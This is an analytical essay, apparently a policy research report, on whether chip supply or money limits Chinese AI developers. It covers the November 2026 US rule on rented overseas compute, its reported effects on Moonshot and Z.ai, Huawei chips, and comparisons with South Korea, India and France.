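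The revenue also goes mainly to whoever runs the model. DeepSeek released R1 under a royalty-free licence, so a host can keep everything it earns from it. Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times, according to the industry ministry, but downloads bring developers reputation rather than income.

Chinese companies can keep the revenue from foreign customers by serving them directly. Computer scientist Zheng Weimin sees a clear path to selling tokens abroad, according to a Global Times interview quoted by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026). But Chinese companies would have to generate those tokens on chips they own or rent, so foreign customers would compete with Chinese ones for the same compute.

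Serving users at home does not guarantee much revenue either. More than 200 million people use the Doubao app each day, but it earns less than a million yuan a day, according to a report cited in ifeng's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is less than 0.005 yuan per user. At the price of Doubao 2.1 Pro, 0.005 yuan buys about 170 tokens of output, or roughly one paragraph.

### How many AI workers a country can employ

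Heim thinks the shortage will matter most when AI systems do the work of employees. In the version of his essay published by RAND, he compared them to remote colleagues one never meets, and argued that the number an economy can employ depends directly on its compute. With ten times as much compute as China, the United States could employ ten times as many AI workers. They would work in fields from drug discovery to AI research, so the advantage would grow over time.

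His argument amounts to a simple formula:

AI workers = operations available for inference per day ÷ (operations per token × tokens per worker per day)

If Chinese companies use half of 2 million B300-equivalents for inference, and each AI worker uses 20 million tokens a day from the model in the earlier example, China could employ about 24 million AI workers. With 8.1 times as much compute, the United States could employ nearly 200 million. China has more than 700 million human workers and the United States about 170 million, so the United States would have around 35 times as many AI workers per human worker.

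Smaller models would reduce the difference. If Chinese companies used a model with 10 billion active parameters while American ones used 40 billion, each Chinese chip could support four times as many AI workers, and a tenfold American advantage would shrink to 2.5-fold. But the Chinese AI workers would be less capable. Yao gave the example of an engineer with ten tasks, of which the best model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five. Someone must then find and correct the mistakes, so he expects businesses to pay for the best model.

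A company could instead let the small model try each task four times. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, at least one of the four will be right 94 per cent of the time. For software with automatic tests, this works as well as using the large model. However, four attempts with a model a quarter of the size take as much computation as one attempt with the large model, so small models save computation only on tasks they usually get right the first time.

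There are many such tasks, and China's policy favours them. JPMorganChase describes America as betting on the most capable models and China as betting on rapid adoption and cheap models that are "good enough". According to Xinhua, more than 30 per cent of China's larger manufacturers already use AI, often for jobs such as spotting tiny defects in products. A system that inspects parts on a production line may need very few chips, so the share of factories using AI is weak evidence of whether China has enough compute for millions of agents.

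Heim's formula also gives only an upper limit, and companies may not know how to use all the AI workers they could run. Yao said that deploying the same model better could bring 10 or even 100 times the return. If so, a country whose companies use AI well could get more from a small stock of chips than a country whose companies use it badly could get from a large one. That advantage would last only until the other country learned to do the same.

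Successful adoption also brings a country closer to the limit of its computing power. Zhou Zhifeng, a partner at the investment firm Qiming, told Xinhua that coding and agents use far more tokens than the chatbots of the previous two or three years. Many Chinese local governments now offer small companies vouchers and loans to buy tokens. Vouchers make AI cheaper for the companies that receive them but don't add chips, so other users have to wait when the data centres are full.

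## What happened when the US restricted rented compute

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced American chips that they could not legally buy. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence even to sell such chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. But in 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, concluded that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules. It repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had come to rent about 36 per cent of their compute abroad.

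BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. According to the notice, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on chip sales.

### What the rule requires

The rule restricts renting by controlling the chips. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (including Hong Kong), Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explain that this requirement applies worldwide. It also covers an operator that buys chips for other customers and later transfers them to Chinese ones.

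"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. To get a chip's rating in these units, one multiplies the trillions of operations it performs each second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it counts for about 16,000 units, and

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750.

Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, gives the same figure of about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s.

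This is a small amount of compute for a near-frontier developer. If 750 H100s ran for 90 days at 35 per cent of their 8-bit rating, they would perform

750 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 4 × 10²⁴

operations, about as many as DeepSeek-R1 took. But 750 H100s equal only 300 B300s, and the four Chinese developers behind ByteDance have an average of about 80,000 B300-equivalents each. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, judged the threshold low enough to cover almost any AI data centre.

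The limit applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres networked to work as one. A Chinese developer could therefore, in principle, rent a few hundred chips at each of many separate sites. That would suit small experiments, which don't need to exchange data with one another, but not a final training run, which needs thousands of closely connected chips. Developers short of chips normally cut experiments to protect the final run, but a shortage caused by this rule could make the final run harder to keep going than the experiments.

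Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster also mention an exception for commercial recommenders, presumably the systems that choose which videos or products to show people. ByteDance would benefit most from this exception.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, subject to reporting. An earlier plan also included Norway and South Africa, according to *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026). Leaving them out makes it easier to build data centres there, but Norwegian operators still need a licence to serve Chinese companies above the threshold. Oracle, despite being American,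 also needs one to keep running its cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia.

### The first reported effects

Moonshot reacted within days by cancelling a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. If a Blackwell chip rents for $3 to $5 an hour, the money would have paid for 3,400 to 5,700 chips for a year, at least ten times the threshold.

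On 26 November Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that the rule could delay the next flagship models of Moonshot and Z.ai (summarised in Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). Moonshot trains its models on rented chips, many of them abroad, and has released a major model about every six months. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, the interval could grow to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 from January 2027 to around the middle of that year.

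A longer interval between releases leaves a company further behind before each new model, even if each model is as good for its time as the last. Suppose a company's flagship is three months behind the leaders at release, and the company releases nothing before its next flagship. Its lag will grow to nine months if it releases a flagship every six months, or to 15 months if it releases one a year. Moonshot could reduce this lag with updates such as K3.1 Pro, but the later training behind that update also took a lot of compute.

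The forecast implies that Moonshot depends on foreign chips more than most Chinese companies do. If a flagship takes a fixed amount of compute for experiments and training, the interval doubles when the company loses half of the compute it uses for development. A loss of 36 per cent, the rented share for China as a whole, would lengthen the interval only to

6 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 9.4 months.

However, Moonshot may plan to keep serving all its users and cut only its research computing. If half its chips serve users, losing a quarter of all its chips would be enough to double the interval. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

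Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, then aimed for the end of the year. One person told Reuters that the new rule could delay the release to early 2027 or later. On 23 November the company instead released GLM-5.4, which it had built on an existing model (yam News (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*). This let it put off a new pretraining run.

The rule cannot be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed November, because it took effect only on the 19th and gave existing providers another 90 days to comply. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American companies' stronger safeguards against distillation for the delay. Z.ai was also trying to train a model four times the size of its previous one, which could easily have taken longer than planned.

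Some suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. yam News cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. In Malaysia, companies invested 123.5 billion ringgit in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of the year, but investors and lenders are now reassessing projects that rely on Chinese customers, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). If lenders withdraw, Chinese companies could find less capacity to rent even where they can get a licence.

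Some contracts are being cancelled for reasons other than the November rule. DayOne, a data centre company, is ending contracts for 18 megawatts, enough to power about 13,000 H100s, with a unit of Megaspeed, a Singaporean firm at the centre of a chip-smuggling investigation. ChinaTechNews' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026) attributes this to Washington's decision to put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist. Megaspeed also gave Chinese customers remote access to chips, so counting all lost capacity as an effect of the November rule would overstate the rule's impact.

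Moonshot is looking for replacements in Europe. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) described the search on 6 November, before the rule restricted such deals. (A neocloud is a company that mainly rents out AI chips.) Constantin reports that Moonshot has since increased its efforts. It might find operators that can get a licence, or spread its work over sites below the threshold, but it could not avoid the rule by renting a large cluster in Europe.

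### How good a test this is

A sudden loss of compute would best test Heim's claim, and the rule comes close to causing one. It also affects some companies much more than others. Moonshot rents compute abroad, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips. If a shortage of compute limits how many training runs a developer can carry out, Moonshot should slow down more than Z.ai.

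Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai also helps separate the effect of losing rented compute from that of safeguards against distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy at about the same time, and a person familiar with Moonshot said that this had slowed its work. The company has since begun to distil Google's and Meta's models. If the safeguards delayed both companies by two months, but Moonshot's next flagship came six months late and Z.ai's two, Moonshot's extra four months would probably be due to compute. If both were equally late, the safeguards would explain the delays at least as well as compute. But the two companies may not rely on distillation to the same extent, and learning to use Chinese chips could also delay Z.ai.

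So far the evidence consists mostly of forecasts. All the expected dates come from unnamed people, and the longest delay assumes that Moonshot loses every foreign chip, which had not happened by early December. People inside a company may also prefer to blame US restrictions for a late model. 황 cites a Reuters report of 12 November that large Chinese cloud companies and AI developers were trying to secure Nvidia capacity abroad before the rule arrived. Any compute they reserved then could hide the rule's effect for a while.

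For China as a whole, even a total loss of rented compute would widen the performance gap only modestly. The American advantage would rise from Pilz and Khan's 8.1 to 1 to between 11 and 13 to 1. With effective compute at the frontier growing twelvefold a year, that adds six to ten weeks to the lag. The forecast delay for Moonshot alone is about six months. A restriction could therefore leave the best Chinese model almost as close to the frontier as before while making it much harder for a company such as Moonshot to keep up. Heim predicted this pattern, but two or three late models would not be enough to establish it.

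### Whether Chinese chips can replace the rented ones

Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to Reuters' sources. Meituan has reportedly already trained a model, LongCat 2.0, entirely on Chinese chips. Such reports usually refer to the run that produced the model, and a company may have run some earlier experiments on other hardware.

The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train the successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips and could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference. The failure helped delay the model by several months.

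The main difficulty is software. Programmers who move a model from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's must replace many of the small programs that carry out each step of the calculation, then check that the new ones give the same results. A slight rounding error may go unnoticed in a short test and ruin a training run weeks later. The programmers must also rework how the model is divided among thousands of chips, because the connections between Huawei's chips run at different speeds from those between Nvidia's.

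Good engineering can recover much of the lost performance. iFlytek, which trains its language models on Huawei hardware, said in 2025 that Ascend chips had at first been only 20 per cent as efficient as Nvidia's for training reasoning models, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80 per cent. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei researchers, describes training a model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30 per cent of their rated performance, which is within the 15 to 35 per cent that Denain and Wu assumed for Nvidia's H800. Huawei's team had an advantage that Moonshot lacks, since it could design the model to suit the chips and ask the people who made them for help.

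Chinese chips do not always make training more expensive. Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, calculated in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that training a model on a trillion tokens would cost 5.08 million yuan with less powerful chips, compared with 6.35 million with high-end ones. Press reports said the less powerful chips included Chinese ones. The 20 per cent saving does not account for the salaries of the engineers who adapted the software, or the months they spent on it.

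Adapting programs to Huawei's chips takes less effort per unit of compute for a final run than for experiments. A final run uses nearly the same program for months, so a company can adapt it once. Researchers change their experimental programs all the time, and an unusual method may need steps that nobody has yet written efficiently for Huawei's chips. If a test then goes badly, they cannot easily tell whether the idea or the adaptation was at fault. A company that switches to Chinese chips may therefore keep up its flagship releases but try fewer new ideas.

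Developers can reduce this problem by matching chips to the type of work. DeepSeek, for example, uses Ascend chips for inference and Nvidia chips for training. Z.ai might do something similar. It said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Ascend chips, but that model has only about 16 billion parameters, and GLM-5.5 is to have 3 trillion. Moonshot could serve some of its users on Chinese chips and reserve any Nvidia chips it can still access inside China for research.

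Huawei appears to make enough chips to supply one Chinese company that loses access to rented compute, but not all of them. At Heim's ratio of three Ascend 910Cs to one B200, Moonshot would need roughly 10,000 to 17,000 Ascends to replace the chips in the cancelled Indonesian deal, or about 1 per cent of the number Huawei will make in 2026. But ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rented the equivalent of about a million H100s abroad, and Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to only 880,000. Replacing all the rented chips would take about 14 months of production at that rate, even if Huawei supplied no other customers, and state-backed buyers and China's largest internet companies also want these chips.

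The November rule may also slow the growth of that supply. Garcia Herrero notes that contract manufacturers such as TSMC and Samsung now need a licence to make chips designed by companies in China or the four South-East Asian countries. Chinese designers will depend even more on Chinese factories.

Beijing could relieve the shortage faster by letting in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, which would provide more than half as much compute as Chinese companies rented abroad. Developers would not have to rewrite software to use them, but Huawei would lose customers.

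### What to watch in 2027

Several dates will show whether the forecasts were right.

| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| January | Kimi K4, if Moonshot keeps its six-month interval |
| 19 January | End of public comments, after which BIS may change the rule |
| 17 February | Deadline for existing data centres to obtain a licence |
| First quarter or later | GLM-5.5, if the rule delays it as one source expects |
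| Around July | Kimi K4, if Moonshot loses all its overseas compute |

An on-time release of K4 would count against the claim only if Moonshot had lost its foreign chips by then. It might have got a licence or used capacity it had reserved in the autumn, or its final run could have been nearly finished when the rule came in. In any of these cases, the model after K4 would be the better test. New restrictions could also complicate the comparison. The Speaker of the House of Representatives has backed legislation to tighten hardware exports, as Sonnenfeld, Pensalwar and colleagues (2026) noted in *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*.

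The rule could widen the gap between China's largest companies and its start-ups, but ByteDance could also lose a lot of compute. A single customer provided 69 per cent of DayOne's revenue in the first half of 2026, and Reuters believed that it was ByteDance (황). If ByteDance lost that compute, it would probably try to buy more chips in China, where it can pay more than Moonshot or Z.ai. The start-ups could then lose compute inside China as well. An early sign of this would be rising rental prices inside China. A later sign would be start-ups releasing models less often while ByteDance and Alibaba kept to their usual pace.

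A fall in the number of near-frontier developers would take longer to appear. Reuters reported delays, not decisions to give up, and a company can stop training large models without announcing it. It might keep improving an old base model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4, or start building on one from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Such updates are also normal while a developer prepares a larger model. But if a developer releases only such updates, and no new flagship, for a year or more, it is probably no longer a near-frontier developer.

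## Whether money rather than chips sets the limit

A Chinese start-up may stop training large models because it has run out of either chips or money. Chinese developers have far less capital and revenue than American ones. If that is the main reason they have less compute, removing limits on chip purchases might not give China many more developers.

### What each country spends

In testimony to the US Congress, which Brookings published, Kyle Chan contrasted Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026. That is about $18 billion a year for Alibaba and an average of about $160 billion for each of the other four companies.

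Both sides have since gone beyond those plans. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, according to BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, and another 118 billion in the next six months, according to 饶 (2026), in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*. Not all of this went on AI, but in 18 months Alibaba invested almost two thirds of the 380 billion yuan it had planned for three years. In October the four American companies expected to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*).

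For China as a whole, Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* projects that spending on AI infrastructure will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan, or $139 billion. It puts American spending at around $800 billion, which is 5.8 times as much. Pilz and Khan estimated that American companies have 8.1 times as much compute, and one can split that ratio into two parts:

8.1 ≈ 5.8 × 1.4.

China spends 5.8 times less and gets about 1.4 times less compute per dollar. The second factor is fairly close to the AI Futures Project's estimate that American restrictions make Chinese companies pay 60 per cent more for compute. The split is rough because it compares one year's spending with chips bought over several years. It also doesn't show that a lack of money causes most of the gap, since a company that can't find chips to buy will also spend less.

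The difference is larger for start-ups. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, or 23 times as much (Stan 2026, *China's AI financing gap*), though the Chinese figure leaves out much of the money from state funds. Yap (2026), in *China's AI startups can match the U.S.'s models*, estimates that Chinese start-ups have access to about a tenth as much money as American ones.

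Zhipu (Z.ai) and MiniMax raised about $1.2 billion between them when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Moonshot, which is still private, raised $3.9 billion in six months and was then closing a round of roughly $2 billion, according to NeuronFeed, a site that tracks AI funding. Anthropic raised more than $80 billion from its share sale alone, according to a New York Times article quoted in Political Wire's *China's AI Ambitions Are Running Into a Money Problem* (2026).

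Chinese developers also earn much less. Rhodium Group found that all of China's AI models brought in about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic report between them. One reason, according to The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*, is that free open models attract users quickly but bring in less cash than closed ones. MiniMax and Zhipu spend more than half of their money on compute for training, according to Dolphin Research, so a shortage of money quickly limits how much compute they can use.

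DeepSeek's chief executive once said that money had never been the company's problem. By November 2026, Stan reported, he was saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." The company had taken outside money in June, after years of relying on the hedge fund it grew out of. An investor told Caixin that DeepSeek wanted the money partly to upgrade its models and partly to keep staff who might otherwise leave for publicly traded competitors.

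### How to tell the two shortages apart

A buyer's compute depends on both its budget and the supply:

chips bought = the smaller of (budget ÷ price) and (chips on offer).

If chips are the limit, buyers compete for them, so the price rises above the world price and hardly any usable capacity sits idle. If money is the limit, the price stays near the world price, and sellers have unsold chips that anyone may legally buy.

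Money can limit how much compute a company has even when the supply of chips sets the limit for its country. Suppose China has a fixed number of chips and an investor gives Moonshot another billion dollars. Moonshot can rent more chips, but only by outbidding someone else, so the country has no more compute than before.

### What Chinese prices show

The evidence points to different limits at different times.

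| Date | Price in China | Comparable price elsewhere | China's price relative to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | About $1.80 an hour to rent an H100 | $1.50 to $3.00 | About the same |
| December 2025 | About $570,000 for a server with eight B300s | $570,000 to $680,000 | About the same |
| June 2026 | More than $1.1 million for the same server | $570,000 to $680,000 | About twice as high |
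| November 2026 | $2.8 to $3.4 million | $570,000 to $680,000 | Four to six times as high |

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had fallen from 180,000 yuan to 75,000. The magazine also cited Chinese reports that up to 80 per cent of newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments and investors had rushed to build data centres for pretraining, often in remote places with cheap electricity, just as many start-ups were giving up pretraining. Asia Financial reported that some contractors had entered the business only to collect subsidies.

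On both tests, chips of this class were not the main limit in early 2025. Data centre owners could not find enough customers willing to pay for what they had built. Chinese developers may still have had less compute than they wanted, because chips scattered across small, remote data centres are of little use for a large training run.

Demand has grown enormously since then, mostly for inference. By mid-2026 most of China's computing capacity was in use. Chinese dealers told the Financial Times that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan. By 9 November it had reached $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Later that month dealers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*). The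 American prices in the table are calculated from that markup, so they are less certain for earlier dates.

Most of this rise came before the November restrictions on rented compute, which suggests that growing demand and stricter action against smuggling had already made chips scarce. Part of the markup pays smugglers for risking prison, so the markup overstates how scarce chips are. But smugglers also ran that risk in December 2025, when the markup was small or zero.

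Rental prices are better evidence, because more companies rent chips than buy smuggled ones. The price of renting a B300 inside China rose by almost 10 per cent between mid-November and early December, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026). In the United States it fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November, so a worldwide change in demand cannot explain the Chinese increase.

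A server can be worth buying even at five times the American price. If it costs $3 million and runs continuously for five years, the hardware costs about $8.60 per chip-hour, only a fifth more than the American rental price, though the rental price includes electricity. At the American purchase price of $600,000, the hardware costs about $1.70 per chip-hour. Buying smuggled servers therefore puts a Chinese company at a large disadvantage to an American company that owns its chips, but at a much smaller one to an American start-up that rents them.

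A chip shortage also raises prices, which leaves developers short of money, as may have happened to 01.AI. The $2 billion that Moonshot was raising would buy about 27,000 B300s at the American price of roughly $75,000 each, including a share of the server, but only about 5,300 on the black market.

### Why licensed chips went unsold

Sales of permitted chips seem to support the opposite conclusion. Nvidia sold few licensed chips to China in the quarter to October 2026, and 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong. Similarly, after the US government allowed H20 sales to resume in summer 2025, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October.

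In both cases the Chinese government discouraged purchases, so the low sales are weak evidence of what companies could afford. At about $30,000 each, the stored H200s would cost $18 billion, or 13 per cent of what Rhodium Group expects China to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. 方 reported that, according to dealers in Shenzhen, B300 servers had sold out and customers were settling for H200s, H100s and even older A100s. Companies that pay black-market prices for H200s could probably afford licensed ones.

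ChinaTechNews' *China Fails To Stop Tech Firms From Using NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the Chinese government had also barred Blackwell chips for AI work, to encourage the use of domestic ones. Chinese buyers of B300s were therefore defying their own government as well as the American one, which makes weak demand even less likely.

Tencent is the clearest case of a large company that had money but not chips. Its capital spending declined in 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips, according to Rhodium Group. Alibaba, which designs its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad, had no such decline. After the supply improved, Tencent spent 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier (Ganglani (2026), in *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). A company that lacked money could not have increased its spending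 so quickly.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November restrictions would make its next Hunyuan model take longer to train. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, expected no effect on the cloud business, which mostly runs finished models and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. Discussing the same restrictions, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might lower its long-term targets for compute and investment. He attributed this to changes in countries' rules rather than a lack of funds. These explanations serve the companies' interests, but Tencent's spending is consistent with them.

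### Where money would be the limit anyway

A developer on the largest American scale would be very expensive for China even at American prices. Epoch AI assumes that a B300 chip costs $40,000, so 1.8 million of them would cost $72 billion. Buying complete servers at $75,000 per chip would raise the cost to $135 billion, almost as much as China is spending on all AI infrastructure in 2026. If China could buy chips freely, it could perhaps afford one such developer, but only if its other developers bought very few chips.

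A near-frontier developer costs much less to equip. A company with 80,000 B300-equivalents, the average for the four developers that trail ByteDance, would need about $6 billion of servers at the American price. Alibaba spends that much in a quarter. Moonshot might be able to buy them after two or three more funding rounds, or it could rent the chips and spread the cost over several years.

Money is also becoming scarcer. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan left over in 2025 after paying for their operations and investments, but in the first half of 2026 they were short by 16 billion. Alibaba alone fell short by another 34 billion yuan in the third quarter, and it sold HK$80 billion of new shares in August to pay for AI. By late November an index of technology shares in Shanghai had fallen 43 per cent since July, according to Stan. Such a fall makes it harder for start-ups to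 raise money by listing. DIGITIMES's *New Chinese AI service startup analysis* forecast a severe shakeout among Zhipu, MiniMax and similar companies as their losses widened.

American companies also have less cash to spare. Rhodium Group found that five of them had $191 billion left over in 2025 but only $14 billion in the first half of 2026. They made up the difference by borrowing $163 billion, mainly through long-term bonds. Chinese AI companies rely on bank loans and share sales and had not yet turned to bonds. Moody's also considers them less financially flexible, according to Caixin Global (2026).

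Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium Group's report, thinks money will probably matter more than chips in the long run. That could well be right for the later 2020s, especially if Chinese factories produce many more chips. But prices in late 2026 suggest chip supply was still the tighter limit for the country as a whole.

The Chinese government could provide more money, but its plans are modest by American standards. It intends to invest about 2 trillion yuan over five years in a national network of data centres, in which at least 80 per cent of the chips are to be Chinese. Trivium China (2026) put the investment at roughly $60 billion a year, compared with $760 billion for the largest American cloud companies in 2026. Rhodium Group expects state investment to keep going into chips rather than into the companies that train frontier models.

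### Countries that can buy chips freely

If export controls were the main reason a country has few capable developers, countries that are allowed to buy any chip should have more such developers. South Korea, India and France have each tried to support their own developers.

South Korea's science ministry began with five teams in August 2025, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. It initially offered each team about 500 Nvidia B200 chips. It planned to eliminate teams roughly every six months until two remained, and to give those two 1,000 chips or more.

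In January 2026 the ministry eliminated two teams. NC AI had scored too low. Naver had done better, but its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen to process images, and the ministry wanted teams to train every part themselves. The next month the ministry added a start-up, Motif Technologies, and offered it 768 B200s, so the second stage began with four teams. By then SK Telecom had trained a model with 519 billion parameters, LG one with 236 billion and Upstage one with about 100 billion.

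The South Korean government had to choose between many teams and few. At 35 per cent of their rated performance, 500 B200s can carry out about 6 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek-R1. A single team with all 2,500 could have carried out 3 × 10²⁵, about as many as it took to train Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yet those two models have almost the same score on Epoch AI's index, so five times as much compute would not have guaranteed a better model.

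Nobody knows at the start which team is best, so the government eliminates teams in stages. It pays for five small attempts and then moves the chips to the teams that did well. The eliminated teams' compute is not entirely wasted if they publish their models and methods. But a team with an unusual approach may need longer than six months to show that it works, and frequent contests reward teams that improve quickly with familiar methods.

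A lack of permission to buy chips did not keep these allocations small. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver over several years. The 2,500 chips offered to the first five teams equal about 1 per cent of that.

India divided a larger pool of chips among more developers. By late 2025 its government had arranged for companies to provide about 38,000 AI chips, which start-ups and researchers could rent for around 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. It had also chosen 12 organisations to build Indian models. The first, Sarvam AI, got to use 4,096 H100 chips for six months. In early 2026 it released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, designed to work well in Indian languages.

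Chips probably did not determine how good Sarvam's models were. 4,096 H100s running at 35 per cent of their rated performance would need about 16 days to carry out as many operations as DeepSeek-R1 took. Sarvam could have done that 11 times in six months, so a single run of that size would have left plenty of compute for experiments. DeepSeek, however, had years of experience and a large team that had already built several generations of models.

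France relied on one private company, Mistral, which former Meta and DeepMind researchers founded in 2023. Mistral trained Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter model, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s and released it in December 2025. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips for a data centre near Paris. In October it released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model with open weights, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the leading open-weight model in December.

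| Country | Developers supported | Chips | In B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Five at first, then four | About 500 B200s offered to each at first, and 768 to the team added later | 500 to 770 per team |
| India | 12 | 4,096 H100s for Sarvam, from a shared pool of about 38,000 chips | 1,600 for Sarvam |
| France | One, with private money | 3,000 H200s for Large 3, and 13,800 GB300s bought later | 1,200, then 13,800 more |

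All of these developers had far fewer chips than the average large Chinese developer, which has 80,000 B300-equivalents. This was mainly because they lacked capital, since they were free to buy more. Mistral's $830 million would have bought only about 2,200 chips at the black-market price in China, so access to legal chips helped it a great deal. It still had much less compute than Chinese companies that had to get around American restrictions but had richer investors.

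Size explains some of the difference. South Korea's economy is about a tenth the size of China's, but in 2025 the country had a sixth as many models on Epoch AI's list of notable models. South Korea therefore had more listed models than China relative to the size of its economy, although being on the list doesn't show that a model is near the frontier.

### Talent, customers and government choices

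These countries also lack China's supply of AI researchers. Chan noted that the Chinese share of researchers at leading AI conferences had reached as much as half in 2022. Many of India's best researchers work for American companies, and cheap chips alone are unlikely to bring them back. China can staff a dozen near-frontier developers at once, so extra chips would be more likely to lead to new developers there than in India.

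Chinese developers also face little American competition at home, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. In India, Sarvam has to compete with products that American companies have given away. In November 2025, for example, OpenAI began offering a free year of its cheaper ChatGPT subscription. South Koreans are among the keenest buyers of ChatGPT subscriptions, so demand for AI is strong there, but much of the revenue goes to OpenAI. Mistral has done better by selling to European companies and governments that want a European supplier. Its annual revenue rate passed $400 million in early 2026. Caixin later put Anthropic's at more than $40 billion.

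The division between China and the United States makes advanced chips harder for Chinese developers to get, but it also keeps their strongest competitors away from their customers. If both barriers disappeared, Chinese companies would have more compute but might have less revenue to pay for it.

Governments can also make a shortage worse by how they allocate chips and money. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 leave developers with less engineering time as well as fewer chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis", but notes that developers spend many hours adapting their models to Chinese chips. A well-funded company can hire more engineers for this work, while a start-up has to take engineers off research.

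Inside China, a few large companies influence who gets money and who gets chips. Tencent has invested in all five of the country's leading AI start-ups and Alibaba in three of them, according to WireScreen (2026), a company that tracks corporate ownership. All the cloud suppliers that Zhipu disclosed before its listing are Chinese (ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*). Tencent and Alibaba also develop their own models, so when compute is short they have to choose between their own researchers and the start-ups they invested in.
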